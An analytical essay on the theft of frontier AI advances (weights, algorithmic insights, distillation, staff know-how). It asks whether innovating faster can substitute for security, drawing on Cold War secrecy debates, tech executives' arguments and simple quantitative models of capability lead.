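# Innovating faster as an answer to the theft of AI advances

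## What can be stolen from an AI developer

Developing a leading AI model takes years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying one can take far less. The finished model is a computer file, and someone who knows the method behind it may be able to explain that method in a few sentences. Rival companies and foreign intelligence services therefore have a reason to steal what they would otherwise have to build. The usual response is protection, meaning measures such as security, secrecy and export controls that prevent or delay others from obtaining an advance. Another response is outpacing, which means advancing faster so that whatever the thief took is soon out of date. How far outpacing can work depends partly on what leaks, because a copied model and a hired engineer give a rival different things, which go out of date at different rates.

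### How developers build a frontier model

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. The core of such a system is a neural network, a program made of many simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets the weights. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the network on smaller, selected datasets and reward it for good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems.

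Once training ends, the weights are the model, so anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. RAND, a US research organisation, calls the weights the crown jewels of a developer's work because they are the product of its investments in data, algorithms and compute.

Compute means the chips and running time needed to train and use AI models. Developers pay for it once during training and again every time someone uses the model. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more of it at both stages. A thief cannot copy compute, so someone has to buy, rent or smuggle the chips. The value of most other thefts depends on how many chips the thief has.

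### Snapshots and flows

A leak can be a snapshot or a flow. A snapshot is taken once and never updated, so a thief who copied a model in January still has January's model in December. A flow is ongoing access that keeps giving the rival new advances. Each advance arrives after a leak delay, the time between the developer making it and the rival obtaining it. The rival then needs more time, called the absorption delay, to put the advance to use.

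The difference matters a great deal for outpacing. A snapshot falls behind as soon as the developer makes further progress. With a flow, that progress leaks too, and the developer stays ahead only by what it achieves during the two delays.

| What leaks | Who can take it | What else the taker needs | Snapshot or flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Insiders with access; intruders in the developer's systems | Chips to run the model; some knowledge of its architecture | Snapshot |
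| Algorithmic insights | Staff and people who talk to them; intruders; sometimes outside observers | Compute, data and engineers | Snapshot for one insight; flow if the source stays in place |
| Code and training data | Insiders; intruders | Compute, and engineers to adapt the material | Snapshot, unless access lasts |
| Chip designs | Staff of the developer or its suppliers; intruders | A factory able to make the chip | Snapshot |
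| Model outputs | Anyone who can use the model | A model to train, and compute to train it | Flow while access lasts |
| Staff know-how | Any employer who can hire the person | Compute, data and colleagues | Snapshot; close to a flow if hiring continues |

### Weights

Stolen weights save the thief the cost of training. Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND studied how to secure weights, gives estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Running a language model, by contrast, usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief may still have to work out the model's exact architecture and must know some machine learning, but Nevo considers these small obstacles. The developer cannot monitor what the thief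 does with the model, and the thief can train away the model's built-in refusals.

Using a model on a large scale takes many chips, even if each answer takes little computing power. According to *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay by the AI policy researcher Brundage on which secrets are worth defending, most AI hardware is used to run models rather than train them. A thief with few chips could use a stolen model for some narrow purpose but could hardly offer it to a whole economy.

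The size of the file containing a model's weights helps the defender a little. Brundage estimates that a trillion weights would fill a few terabytes. Nobody can memorise that much data, so a thief needs an insider or access to the machines that store it. Those machines are mostly in data centres, although Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on defending them, noted that some copies were still on researchers' laptops.

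Stolen weights are the clearest case of a snapshot, and how old the snapshot is at the start depends on which model the thief takes. Leading models spend months inside the company before release, so a thief who waits for the released version remains a follower, as Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. To reach the frontier, the thief must steal an unreleased model. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models limits the value of stolen weights. Nevo thought it might in competition between countries, though even there the theft could be worth years to the thief. He thought newer models made no difference if the thief wanted to do serious harm with the stolen one.

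Outpacing a thief is harder when the stolen model can itself do AI research, because the model raises the thief's rate of progress as well as its starting point. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, part of an essay series on the race to build advanced AI, describes a scenario in which a rival steals such a model and uses it to automate its own research, so that a single theft keeps producing new advances.

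### Algorithmic insights

An algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run models better. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts these insights by the stage at which developers use them. Some concern pre-training, like the transformer, the network design behind most current models. Others improve a model after pre-training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer, or make a finished model cheaper to run. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance.

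A thief who learns an insight still needs compute, data and skilled engineers to turn it into a working model, and a thief without them may do better to sell it. But a good insight can improve every model its owner later trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore judge some insights more valuable than any single set of weights.

Their report also gives insights a "shelf life", which ends when a better method comes along or when others make the same discovery. Some insights give an edge for only weeks, others for years. Innovating faster helps a developer only when its next method replaces the old one. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, and leading developers still build on it. If a rival had stolen it then, later progress would not have made it useless.

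Small insights are also hard to keep secret because they are in code, documents and conversations as well as in people's memories. The experts RAND consulted rated approaches through people as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. Unlike a single conversation, a source who stays in the job can keep supplying new insights as the developer finds them.

Outsiders can infer some insights from a product without stealing anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example. Brundage notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described a similar approach only a few months after OpenAI demonstrated its own.

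### Code, training data and chip designs

A training idea may fit into a sentence, but the complete software for a training run can come to tens of thousands of lines, and a thief who has that code avoids much of the trial and error of making the idea work. The thief still needs compute, and engineers who can adapt the code to different machines. Stealing training data saves the work of collecting and cleaning it, and sometimes the expense of paying experts to write it. The data is bulky (GPT-4's was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes), so stealing all of it requires copying very large files, as stealing weights does, while an idea can be overheard in conversation. The thief gets no later updates to the code or data without continued access. Code probably ages faster because developers rewrite it all the time, whereas a well-made set of problems and solutions can serve for several generations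 of models.

Some AI developers also design their own chips, and these designs leak too. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. A design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip, and few factories can make the most advanced chips. US export controls cover manufacturing equipment as well as finished chips, so anyone in China who took a design might wait years for a product. Chip design leaks probably have the longest absorption delay of all the leaks here, which gives the original designer time to release a successor.

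### Model outputs and distillation

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". In the simplest form, a developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have refined highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

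*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other ways to use a teacher model. The teacher can write out its reasoning step by step for the student to learn from, filter errors out of training data, or grade the student's attempts at a problem. None of this requires access to the weights, so a developer may guard them perfectly and still have some of the model's abilities copied. Whoever copies them needs a reasonably good model to start from and the compute to train it.

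Distillation gives the taker a continuing flow of advances for as long as it can use the service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of extracting its models' abilities on a large scale. Anthropic released a new model while one of them, MiniMax, was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model. The leak delay was about a day from release, plus however long Anthropic had used the model internally. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in a joint advisory that Chinese companies had run such campaigns since at least late 2024.

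Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly push the frontier forward. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by a researcher who builds open models, relays an argument that this limit even helps the leaders, because companies that depend on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. CNAS is more concerned, arguing that distillation lets Chinese developers make larger gains at each step and frees their scarce compute for other work. The limit may also be stricter for some uses than for others, since a student model that learns from graded attempts does more than imitate.

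The word "theft" is open to dispute. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Interconnects calls the technique an industry standard and prefers the term "abuse" for cases where someone gets around a provider's restrictions. Elon Musk conceded in a trial against OpenAI that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. According to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, weights and private training methods easily qualify as trade secrets in US law, but it is harder to determine whether the outputs a public service gives its customers do.

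### Know-how that leaves with staff

People change employers often in this industry, and Brundage remarks that they bring secrets with them. Some take files. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) describes recent lawsuits in which companies accuse former employees of taking model-related secrets in their last days at work. But much of what a researcher knows isn't in any file, such as which experiments failed or what to try when a training run goes wrong. This knowledge isn't worth much until the new employer supplies compute, data and colleagues.

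A researcher who leaves an AI developer knows the state of its work as of their departure. That knowledge becomes outdated, but the skill of solving such problems lasts much longer. A company that hires from the same rival every few months gets close to a continuous supply of current information, and it may do so legally.

### Outpacing and its neighbours

A developer that relies on outpacing accepts that an advance has leaked to a rival, or soon will, and counts on having a better one by the time the rival can use it. Four other policies are easy to confuse with this one.

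A developer that releases a model openly gives its advance away deliberately. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 for anyone to download. Such a company may count on its next model to keep customers, but it may equally want wide use or goodwill and have no plan to stay ahead.

Secrecy is meant to prevent leaks, or at least delay them. The leading developers have largely stopped publishing their advances, according to Situational Awareness.

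Export controls limit the chips a thief can use to run a stolen model or train a successor, but they don't make the model file harder to copy. Anthropic argues that they also limit distillation, which requires advanced chips at large scale.

The threat of punishment can deter theft even if the developer makes no further advances. In April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish foreign entities that distil American models without permission.

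A laboratory can keep its work closed and still rely on outpacing those who steal it. In 2025, Google kept the weights of its Gemini 2.5 models to itself, and its engineers had an internal-only coding assistant, trained on the company's own data, to speed up their work. Yet Delaney and Acharya report that Google rated its security for those models at only the second of RAND's five levels, and withstanding the most capable attackers takes the fifth. If a determined state had stolen the weights, Google's lead over that state would have depended on how soon Google had something better, whether or not it had chosen outpacing as a strategy.

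Google combined some protection with speed, and most developers do the same in varying proportions. The disagreement is over whether outpacing thieves could replace protection or can only add to it, as a fallback for when security fails. If it could replace protection, a developer could leave its secrets poorly guarded and put the effort into research. Protection tends to slow research because, as Brundage points out, some employees find it harder to contribute when fewer of them may access the weights. That slowdown weakens a developer's ability to outpace thieves, but giving up security to avoid it lets them take more, and sooner.

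## The argument for outpacing and who has made it

Decades before there were AI models worth stealing, American scientists and officials argued for relying more on speed than on secrecy in weapons research. They still wanted to keep some of that research secret. Since 2024, several technology executives have applied similar reasoning to AI. The full argument for outpacing has six premises, but each of these people defended only some of them.

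### The six premises

1. Nobody can stop leaks at a bearable cost.
2. What leaks soon loses its value, because newer work replaces it.
3. Taking is not using. A copier needs time, compute and skill to put an advance to use, and so stays behind.
4. Protection slows the protector more than the thief. Researchers who cannot share their work make slower progress, while spies are practised at getting round barriers.
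5. Security depends on relative position, meaning how far the leader is ahead of its rivals and not what those rivals can do in absolute terms.
6. The leader can go faster without giving up needed care, such as testing a system before using it.

According to this argument, whoever leads in AI should respond to theft by advancing faster. Speed is a fallback for when security fails in the modest form of the argument, and a replacement for security in the radical form.

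Both forms assume that the thief stays behind. Whether that happens depends on how long a stolen advance remains useful and how long the thief needs to put it to use. A method that is useful for six months is useless to a thief who needs a year to adopt it. If the method is useful for ten years, the same thief can still use it for nine. If the thief keeps stealing new advances, the leader can rely only on the thief's delays.

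Neither form of the argument works unless security depends on how far ahead the leader is. If a stolen model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it can still do so after the leader has built a better model. The premise about care is also necessary, because a leader that speeds up by skipping tests may stay ahead of the thief and still come to harm.

The radical form of the argument needs the further premise that protection slows the developer more than the thief. Otherwise the developer has no reason to drop protection, because even if nobody can stop leaks, protection can delay a thief, and each month of delay adds to the developer's lead. Someone who thinks protection slows the developer very little can therefore accept the other five premises and still want both speed and protection.

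### Openness and speed

Many defences of openness resemble arguments for outpacing because they claim that openness speeds up research, but they usually don't claim that innovating faster is an adequate answer to theft. A company that keeps its work secret may still rely entirely on speed to stay ahead, and scientists who publish everything may not care who is ahead.

The two ideas can even conflict, because publishing an advance lets rivals have it without waiting for a leak. Suppose a rival makes progress only by copying. It obtains a closed developer's advances after six months and needs another six to use them, so it is a year behind. If the developer starts publishing, the rival will be only six months behind, and the developer must advance twice as fast to keep the same capability lead. But if the developer's secrets were already leaking within a week, publishing shortens its lead by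 less than a week, and even a small gain in speed would make up for that. The case for openness as a way to stay ahead therefore depends heavily on how fast secrets leak.

### Bohr, Teller and the Seitz task force

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought that secrecy was the best weapon of a dictatorship and that openness should be the best weapon of a democracy. According to Kantrowitz (1989), an American engineer who based an essay on the phrase, Bohr was mainly concerned with how the world could live with nuclear weapons. He tried and failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill of the value of openness. Bohr expected openness to improve understanding between nations as well as speed up research, but this does not amount to claiming that a country that innovates fast enough can ignore spies.

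Bohr's opinion was quoted again in the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory group. In late 1969 the board set up a task force on secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz. In its report (Defense Science Board, 1970), the task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and it advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for vital information. It gave no data for either figure, and both figures cover independent discovery as well as spying. Britain and China, for example, had soon developed hydrogen bombs even though the United States and the Soviet Union had gone to great lengths to keep theirs secret.

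The task force also thought secrecy was holding back American research, and warned that restrictions on technical information might hinder Americans at least as much as foreign countries willing to spy. It pointed out that the US lead in microwave electronics and computers grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and that work on nuclear reactors sped up after a similar decision in the 1950s. These examples are consistent with its view, but the task force could not show how the same fields would have fared under secrecy. Its evidence on recruitment was more direct, since laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to attract the best scientists.

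It mainly proposed cutting the volume of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 per cent. Most of what stayed classified would become public automatically after one to five years, whereas much top-secret technical material at the time took twelve. The proposal was partly meant to improve protection, because officials could enforce the rules more strictly with fewer documents to guard.

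The report comes closest to arguing for outpacing in a passage that defends secrecy. The task force accepted that, to get the most out of its lead, the Pentagon might hide the size and direction of a programme as it neared production. But it warned that such a lead would be "transitory unless each advance is followed by another". Secrecy was meant to give the United States time to exploit each advance while further research produced the next one.

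Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, was a member of the task force. Some members believed that the country would gain more in the long run from complete openness, but the report does not name them, so Teller's membership links him only to the text the group agreed on. That text argued for much less secrecy but called complete openness impractical for the time being, and it does not support leaving weapons programmes unguarded.

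### Security by accomplishment

In 1982 senior Reagan administration officials were calling for tighter controls on scientific communication because they feared that American research was strengthening the Soviet military. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set up a panel under the physicist Dale Corson to study the matter. Its 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency and a former under secretary of defense. The National Academies also arranged for US intelligence agencies to give the panel secret briefings.

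*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a report by a National Academies panel, comes closer to making the full argument for outpacing than anything else from the period. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security through secrecy." It argued that a country's long-term safety depends on its scientific and economic strength, to which open research contributes. The panel admitted that new findings would inevitably reach the Soviet Union, but accepted this risk because it believed the United States could develop new technology fast enough to stay ahead.

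The panel reasoned in part that the Soviet Union could take a technology without being able to put it to use. Soviet weapons designers were conservative, and Soviet secrecy made it hard for them to learn what their own country's scientists knew. American industry was better at absorbing new technology. In a footnote, however, the panel mentioned a claim that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often and could therefore bring new technology into service sooner. The panel had not been able to investigate this, although its confidence in the American lead depended partly on whether the claim was true.

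The panel's evidence also supports a narrower claim than its slogan. The panel saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss of technology, but it concluded that the Soviet Union had done significant damage by other means, such as buying equipment, spying and illegal trade. It used "accomplishment" mainly to argue for leaving university research alone, and it wanted strict protection for whatever the government did classify.

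President Reagan later cited Corson in a directive that seemed to keep fundamental research as unrestricted as possible. Harold Relyea, who wrote a book on national security controls on science, judged that the directive reflected the panel's advice imperfectly. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive government secrecy, cites his judgement.

### Fast-moving fields as a reason for controls

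The panel allowed for a few cases in which the government might limit access to university research without classifying it. The research had to meet all of these conditions:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
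- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then the limits were mild. A contract could exclude citizens of certain countries from a project, or give the government 60 days to ask for changes to a paper before publication.

Under the first condition, rapid progress is a reason for controls, whereas an advocate of outpacing would expect it to make controls less necessary. The panel's examples confirm this reading. The panel wanted no controls on the science behind aircraft design, which had obvious military importance but was developing slowly. Its clearest example of a field that might need controls was microelectronics.

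The two views are compatible, since a stolen technique in a fast-moving field goes out of date quickly but may give the thief a large advantage while it is new. The panel was concerned with fields where discoveries are also applied quickly, so a rival could use one before it went out of date. Fast progress therefore defeats theft only if the stolen technique goes out of date before the thief can apply it, and the same conditions that help the leader turn research into products may also help the thief.

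Much AI research would meet the first condition, since developers can start using a new training method within months. It is less likely to meet the last one, because Chinese developers now make and publish many advances of their own.

### Kantrowitz on why secrecy slows research

Kantrowitz gave a fuller explanation of how secrecy slows research. He accepted that openness also helps adversaries but called it a weapon only because he thought an open society gains more from it than its adversaries do. He had long peacetime rivalries in mind.

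In Kantrowitz's account, research advances by trying out ideas and removing errors. A new idea usually has to win support outside an organisation before its leaders will listen, and in a secret project it has no outside audience. Errors are also harder to remove in secret. Some are "cherished", meaning that powerful people have staked their money or reputation on them. In open science, critics can attack such errors at conferences and in journals, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight that the more powerful side tends to win. Kantrowitz expected secrecy to hinder large technical leaps most, since small improvements require less invention.

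He thought secrecy could work well for a short time. People gradually learn to abuse it by watching others get away with it, so a new organisation formed in an emergency may do good work before the habit spreads. He explained the success of secret research in the Second World War this way.

Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like him are biased towards openness, and he offered few cases to support his account. The leading AI developers are evidence against it, since they have largely stopped publishing their advances and still make rapid progress. Competition may explain this, because a company that clings to a bad idea loses customers to one that doesn't. Kantrowitz mentioned free markets as an alternative to public scrutiny. His argument is probably stronger against a single secret government project than against several competing companies.

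He listed AI among the technologies whose military uses might one day compare with those of nuclear weapons, and he thought the world would need more openness to live with them. But he was explaining why open research is faster, not whether a stolen advance becomes useless when its owner makes further progress.

### What the Cold War authors would still guard

All three texts make exceptions for information that openness would make dangerous.

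| Text | What to guard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | Detailed designs and special manufacturing techniques | They preserve a lead while a system is nearing production |
| Defense Science Board | Major weaknesses of systems in use | An enemy could exploit them, especially before repairs are complete |
| Defense Science Board | Military plans and intelligence sources | Plans may fail and sources may dry up if the enemy learns of them |
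| National Academies | Properties of actual weapons | An enemy could develop countermeasures |
| National Academies | Production know-how in fast-moving fields | A rival could put it to military use soon |
| Kantrowitz | Designs of decoy warheads | An enemy could tell the decoys from the real warheads |
| Kantrowitz | Positions of submarines | Keeping them secret clearly adds to a country's strength |

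Further research does little to protect many of these secrets. An enemy who knows a flaw in a submarine can exploit it for as long as that submarine is at sea, even if its owner has already designed a better one.

For AI, the advice to publish research and guard designs near production would mean publishing general ideas while protecting weights and complete training code. A developer that releases an open-weight model does almost the reverse, because it gives away the finished product. The Cold War texts therefore support open research more than they support open weights.

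### Zuckerberg's two versions

In July 2024 Meta released new open-weight Llama models, along with a letter in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded to the worry that open models help China. According to TIME, he wrote that China was good at espionage and that most technology companies were far from able to stop it from stealing their models' weights. If American developers closed their models, he expected a few large companies and America's adversaries to have the best ones, while universities and small businesses went without. He also thought closed development would make the United States less likely to lead at all.

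ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, quotes his alternative, an open ecosystem whose leading companies work closely with the US government and its allies. He believed that this could give them a "sustainable first-mover advantage". Since rivals can download an open-weight model as soon as anyone else, the advantage would have to come from using it sooner or better. His argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that taking an advance is not the same as using it.

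Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, objected that Zuckerberg admits advanced AI is easy to steal and then gives it away. Zuckerberg's reasoning is strongest when a state would steal the weights within days anyway, because publishing them then changes little. It is weaker if theft would take a year or might fail, and it doesn't cover people who could never have stolen the model but can easily download it. ChinaTalk points out that companies' commercial interests also differ, since OpenAI sells access to its models and needs to protect them, while Meta mainly wants to use AI in its own products.

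Zuckerberg put more emphasis on speed in his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that competitors copy and absorb AI innovations within months. He argued that even a two-month lead is very valuable because people always want the most advanced model, or the best one at a given price. He warned that delaying American releases by as little as a month could put the country's lead at risk.

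This may be right about customers, who can change to a better product within days, but it shows much less about security. A two-month-old model is no longer the best available, but it can still be useful to a government that wants it for surveillance or hacking. To support outpacing as a defence against theft, Zuckerberg would need to show that the older model has stopped being useful for such purposes.

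Besides faster innovation, he wants to keep export controls on chips, which he credits with slowing foreign developers. But he defends distillation on the principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe, and argues that American open models need it to compete. He would therefore restrict foreign rivals' compute but leave open one of the ways they copy American models. He also promised that Meta would resume releasing some open models. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, a news report on the essay, the company was opening the weights of a new one, Muse Glimmer.

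Zuckerberg's essay discusses the need for care, which the Cold War authors largely left aside. He proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of their models, so that it can fix weaknesses in important computer systems without delaying a release. This is a serious attempt to combine speed with care, because some of the safety work would happen during training. It would help most with known kinds of attack and less with problems that appear only in the finished model. Zuckerberg concedes that if American developers get more than a few months ahead, taking more time to reduce new risks may be safer. How long the leader can pause therefore depends on the size of its lead, since a one-month pause would use up half of a two-month lead.

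### Horowitz and Andreessen

Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is more dismissive of secrecy. The firm's summary of an interview with him, *Ben Horowitz* (a16z, 2026), calls keeping secrets at Google and OpenAI "always a delusion" because the companies employ so many Chinese nationals. It blames a policy of closed models for locking up American innovation while Chinese open models spread around the world. Employees' nationality is not evidence that they leak, and the summary contains no other evidence. A later podcast, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), covers proposals to restrict open models. Horowitz considers open models critical for security, innovation and competition. He objects that secrecy fails and slows American companies down, which would be a reason for openness even if stolen models did not go out of date.

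His business partner Marc Andreessen appeared to draw the opposite conclusion from poor security. In March 2024 he argued on social media with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who defended closed models. Fortune (2024) reported that Khosla asked him, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Andreessen replied that American AI labs were the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and an easy target for Chinese spies. The obvious conclusion, he wrote, was that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized".

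Andreessen explained that he did not want the government to intervene and was mainly mocking closed development (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*). The post makes most sense as an attempt to show that Khosla's position leads to an absurd conclusion. If AI were like the atomic bomb, a private company with weak security would be the wrong place to build it. Andreessen expected his readers to reject that conclusion and therefore the comparison to the bomb.

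He gave his own view the same month in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, which a16z published as *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024). He said stealing software from a company is easy because a thief only has to get a cleaner to plug a USB stick into a machine at night. He therefore argued that programmers shouldn't depend on hiding their code. They should publish it, let many people look for flaws, and design it to stay secure even when attackers can read it.

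This is sound advice for keeping attackers out of a computer system, but it doesn't address the theft of AI models. Publishing a banking program's code can help people fix it, and a thief gains little from copying a well-designed program. But someone who steals an AI model wants its abilities, which are just as useful when the code has no flaws.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of the labs' security in Situational Awareness was hardly more favorable than Andreessen's, but he took the weakness as a reason to strengthen security. Both men could point to how easily a thief might get in. This is good evidence about poorly protected companies, but it doesn't establish that leaks can't be stopped without unreasonable sacrifice, because a company that made a serious effort might do much better.

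## When faster progress makes a stolen advance obsolete

A simple mathematical model can show when a stolen advance becomes obsolete, meaning no longer useful for the rival's purpose. It combines the leader's speed of progress, the rival's own speed and the time the rival takes to obtain and apply what it steals. The model is illustrative and doesn't come from a published source.

A leader's time lead is the number of months its rival needs to reach the leader's present level, and its capability lead is the difference between their best systems today. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, gives a rough measure of the capability lead, though it doesn't directly measure danger or usefulness. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two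 years. At that rate, a 10-point lead would be worth about eight and a half months of progress.

### A leak that continues

Imagine a spy who stays inside the leading company and passes on everything it develops. Each advance takes two months to reach the rival (the leak delay), and the rival needs another four months to put it to use (the absorption delay). The total delay, T, is six months. A rival that relies entirely on this spy always has what the leader had six months ago, so the leader's time lead is T however fast it works. If the leader advances at g points a year, then:

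capability lead = g × T

If the leader improves by 14 points a year and its rival is six months behind, the capability lead is 7 points. If the leader doubles its speed, the capability lead grows to 14 points, but the rival is still six months behind. Faster progress therefore helps a leader that needs better systems than its rival has, but not one that needs more time before the rival catches up, for example to test a dangerous system.

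Protection lengthens the delay, T. Because the capability lead is the product of speed and T, speed and protection make each other more valuable. An extra month of delay adds about 1.2 points to the lead of a developer advancing at 14 points a year, and about 2.3 points at 28 points a year. A fast developer therefore gains more from good security than a slow one, which weakens the case for replacing protection with speed.

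Protection may also slow research, but it can still pay off. Suppose new security rules raise T by half, from six months to nine, and slow the leader by 10 per cent, from 14 points a year to 12.6. The capability lead rises from 7 points to 9.45, which is 35 per cent more. The rules would have to slow research by a third before the leader was no better off than without them. (In general, if protection multiplies the delay by m, the break-even slowdown is 1 − 1/m.)

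| Increase in the total delay | Slowdown that cancels the gain in capability lead |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of security, because guarding secrets mainly lengthens the leak delay, which is only part of T. In the example, doubling the leak delay from two months to four raises T by a third, and a 25 per cent slowdown would cancel the gain. If the spy needs only two days to pass on an advance, doubling that adds two days to a total of about four months, and even a 2 per cent slowdown would more than cancel the gain. Zuckerberg and others think a capable state can take what it wants almost at once, and if that is so, they are right to prefer speed.

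A leak makes no difference if the rival makes the discovery itself before it can use the stolen version. If using a stolen discovery takes six months and the rival's own researchers are only four months behind, the leader is four months ahead with or without the theft. Better security would not lengthen that lead, and faster spying would shorten it only by saving more than two months. The effect of theft therefore depends heavily on how far behind imitators are in practice. But a rival that is level overall can still lack a particular technique, and it can combine a stolen technique with its own work. Theft is worthless to it only if it is close behind in every area the spy can report on.

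### How long a stolen advance stays useful

A rival 7 points behind can still do a lot with what it has stolen. Suppose its purpose requires a system within D points of the frontier. D may be small for a company trying to win customers. It may be larger for a government that wants to break into networks, because defenders are slow to install the leader's newest systems.

Once the rival has copied an advance, the frontier moves away from it at g points a year, so the advance stays useful for D/g years. The rival spends T of that time obtaining and absorbing it. What remains is:

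period of use = D/g − T

If D is 14 points for some purpose and the leader gains 14 points a year, its present speed, an advance stays useful for a year. A rival with a six-month delay can use it for the remaining six months. If the leader doubles its speed, the advance becomes obsolete after six months, just as the rival becomes able to use it. For a purpose with a D of 5 points, the present speed is already enough, because the advance becomes obsolete in a little over four months.

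Innovating faster therefore defeats the thief when the capability lead, g × T, is at least D. Either faster progress or a longer delay can make the lead that large. If advances keep leaking, a lead of at least D leaves the rival with nothing useful, but with any smaller lead the rival always has something useful, because a newer advance arrives before the old one becomes obsolete.

For some purposes, such as making a pathogen, D has no limit. The calculation also applies only when each advance replaces the last, so it doesn't cover lasting methods such as the transformer.

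### Inventing and copying in economics

Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, modeled a similar contest between a North that invents new goods and a South that can make only those it has learned to copy. The total number of goods grows at a fixed rate (the innovation rate), and each year the South learns to make a fixed share (the transfer rate) of the goods that only the North could make. In the long run, the ratio of new goods to copied goods settles at the innovation rate divided by the transfer rate.

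If the world has 100 goods that only the North can make and 200 that the South has copied, an innovation rate of 5 per cent of these 300 goods means the North invents 15 more in a year. At a transfer rate of 10 per cent, the South learns to make 10 of the North's original 100. The North then has 105 goods to itself and the South can make 210, so the ratio is still one to two, which is the innovation rate divided by the transfer rate.

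This result closely resembles the formula for a continuing leak. If the South learns to make a tenth of the North's exclusive goods each year, a good stays exclusive for ten years on average. Dividing by the transfer rate is the same as multiplying by this average delay, so the North's advantage is again speed times delay. The North can double the ratio by inventing twice as fast or by making copying take twice as long. If the North stops inventing, the South gradually learns to make everything, and the North loses its advantage, including its higher wages.

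In Krugman's model, however, goods never become obsolete. People keep buying the old ones alongside the new, and the South earns a living from them. Krugman was explaining differences in income, and a country's share of new goods is a sensible measure for that purpose, but it is a poor measure of what an enemy can do with an old weapon. He also treated the rates of innovation and technology transfer as fixed and independent, so protection cannot slow innovation in his model.

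Sampson's *Technology Gaps, Trade, and Income* models countries that both innovate and learn from others, with the ease of each varying by industry. When knowledge spreads slowly, innovators keep a larger advantage. The same probably applies within AI. A chip design takes rivals a long time to copy, so its owner can extend its lead in the meantime by innovating faster, whereas a simple training idea may take almost no time to copy. A developer could sensibly rely on speed to protect chip designs and on secrecy to protect simple training ideas.

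### A single theft

In the simplest case of a snapshot, the rival can use the stolen model at once, and the leader's capability lead drops to zero. The rival then improves the model at its own rate, f, while the leader improves at rate g, so the lead grows back at g − f points a year.

If the leader advances at 14 points a year and the rival at 10, the lead grows by 4 points a year. A leader that lost a 10-point lead to theft would therefore need two and a half years to regain it. If the rival advances at 13 points a year, the leader needs ten years. If both advance at the same rate, the leader never regains its lead.

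Speeding up helps more after a one-time theft than against a continuing leak. If the leader goes from 14 points a year to 16, it is only a seventh faster, but its lead grows by 6 points a year instead of 4 and is back to 10 points after 20 months. Outpacing works best in this case because the thief's copy ages and all of the leader's extra progress adds to its lead. The benefit disappears if the rival speeds up by the same amount.

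Delaying the rival's use of the stolen model also helps. Suppose the rival needs four months to get the model working and can't improve on it until then. The leader gains almost 5 points during that time, so its lead never falls to zero, and it regains its full 10-point lead 20 months after the theft. In this example, the four-month delay shortens the recovery by exactly as much as raising the leader's speed by a seventh would.

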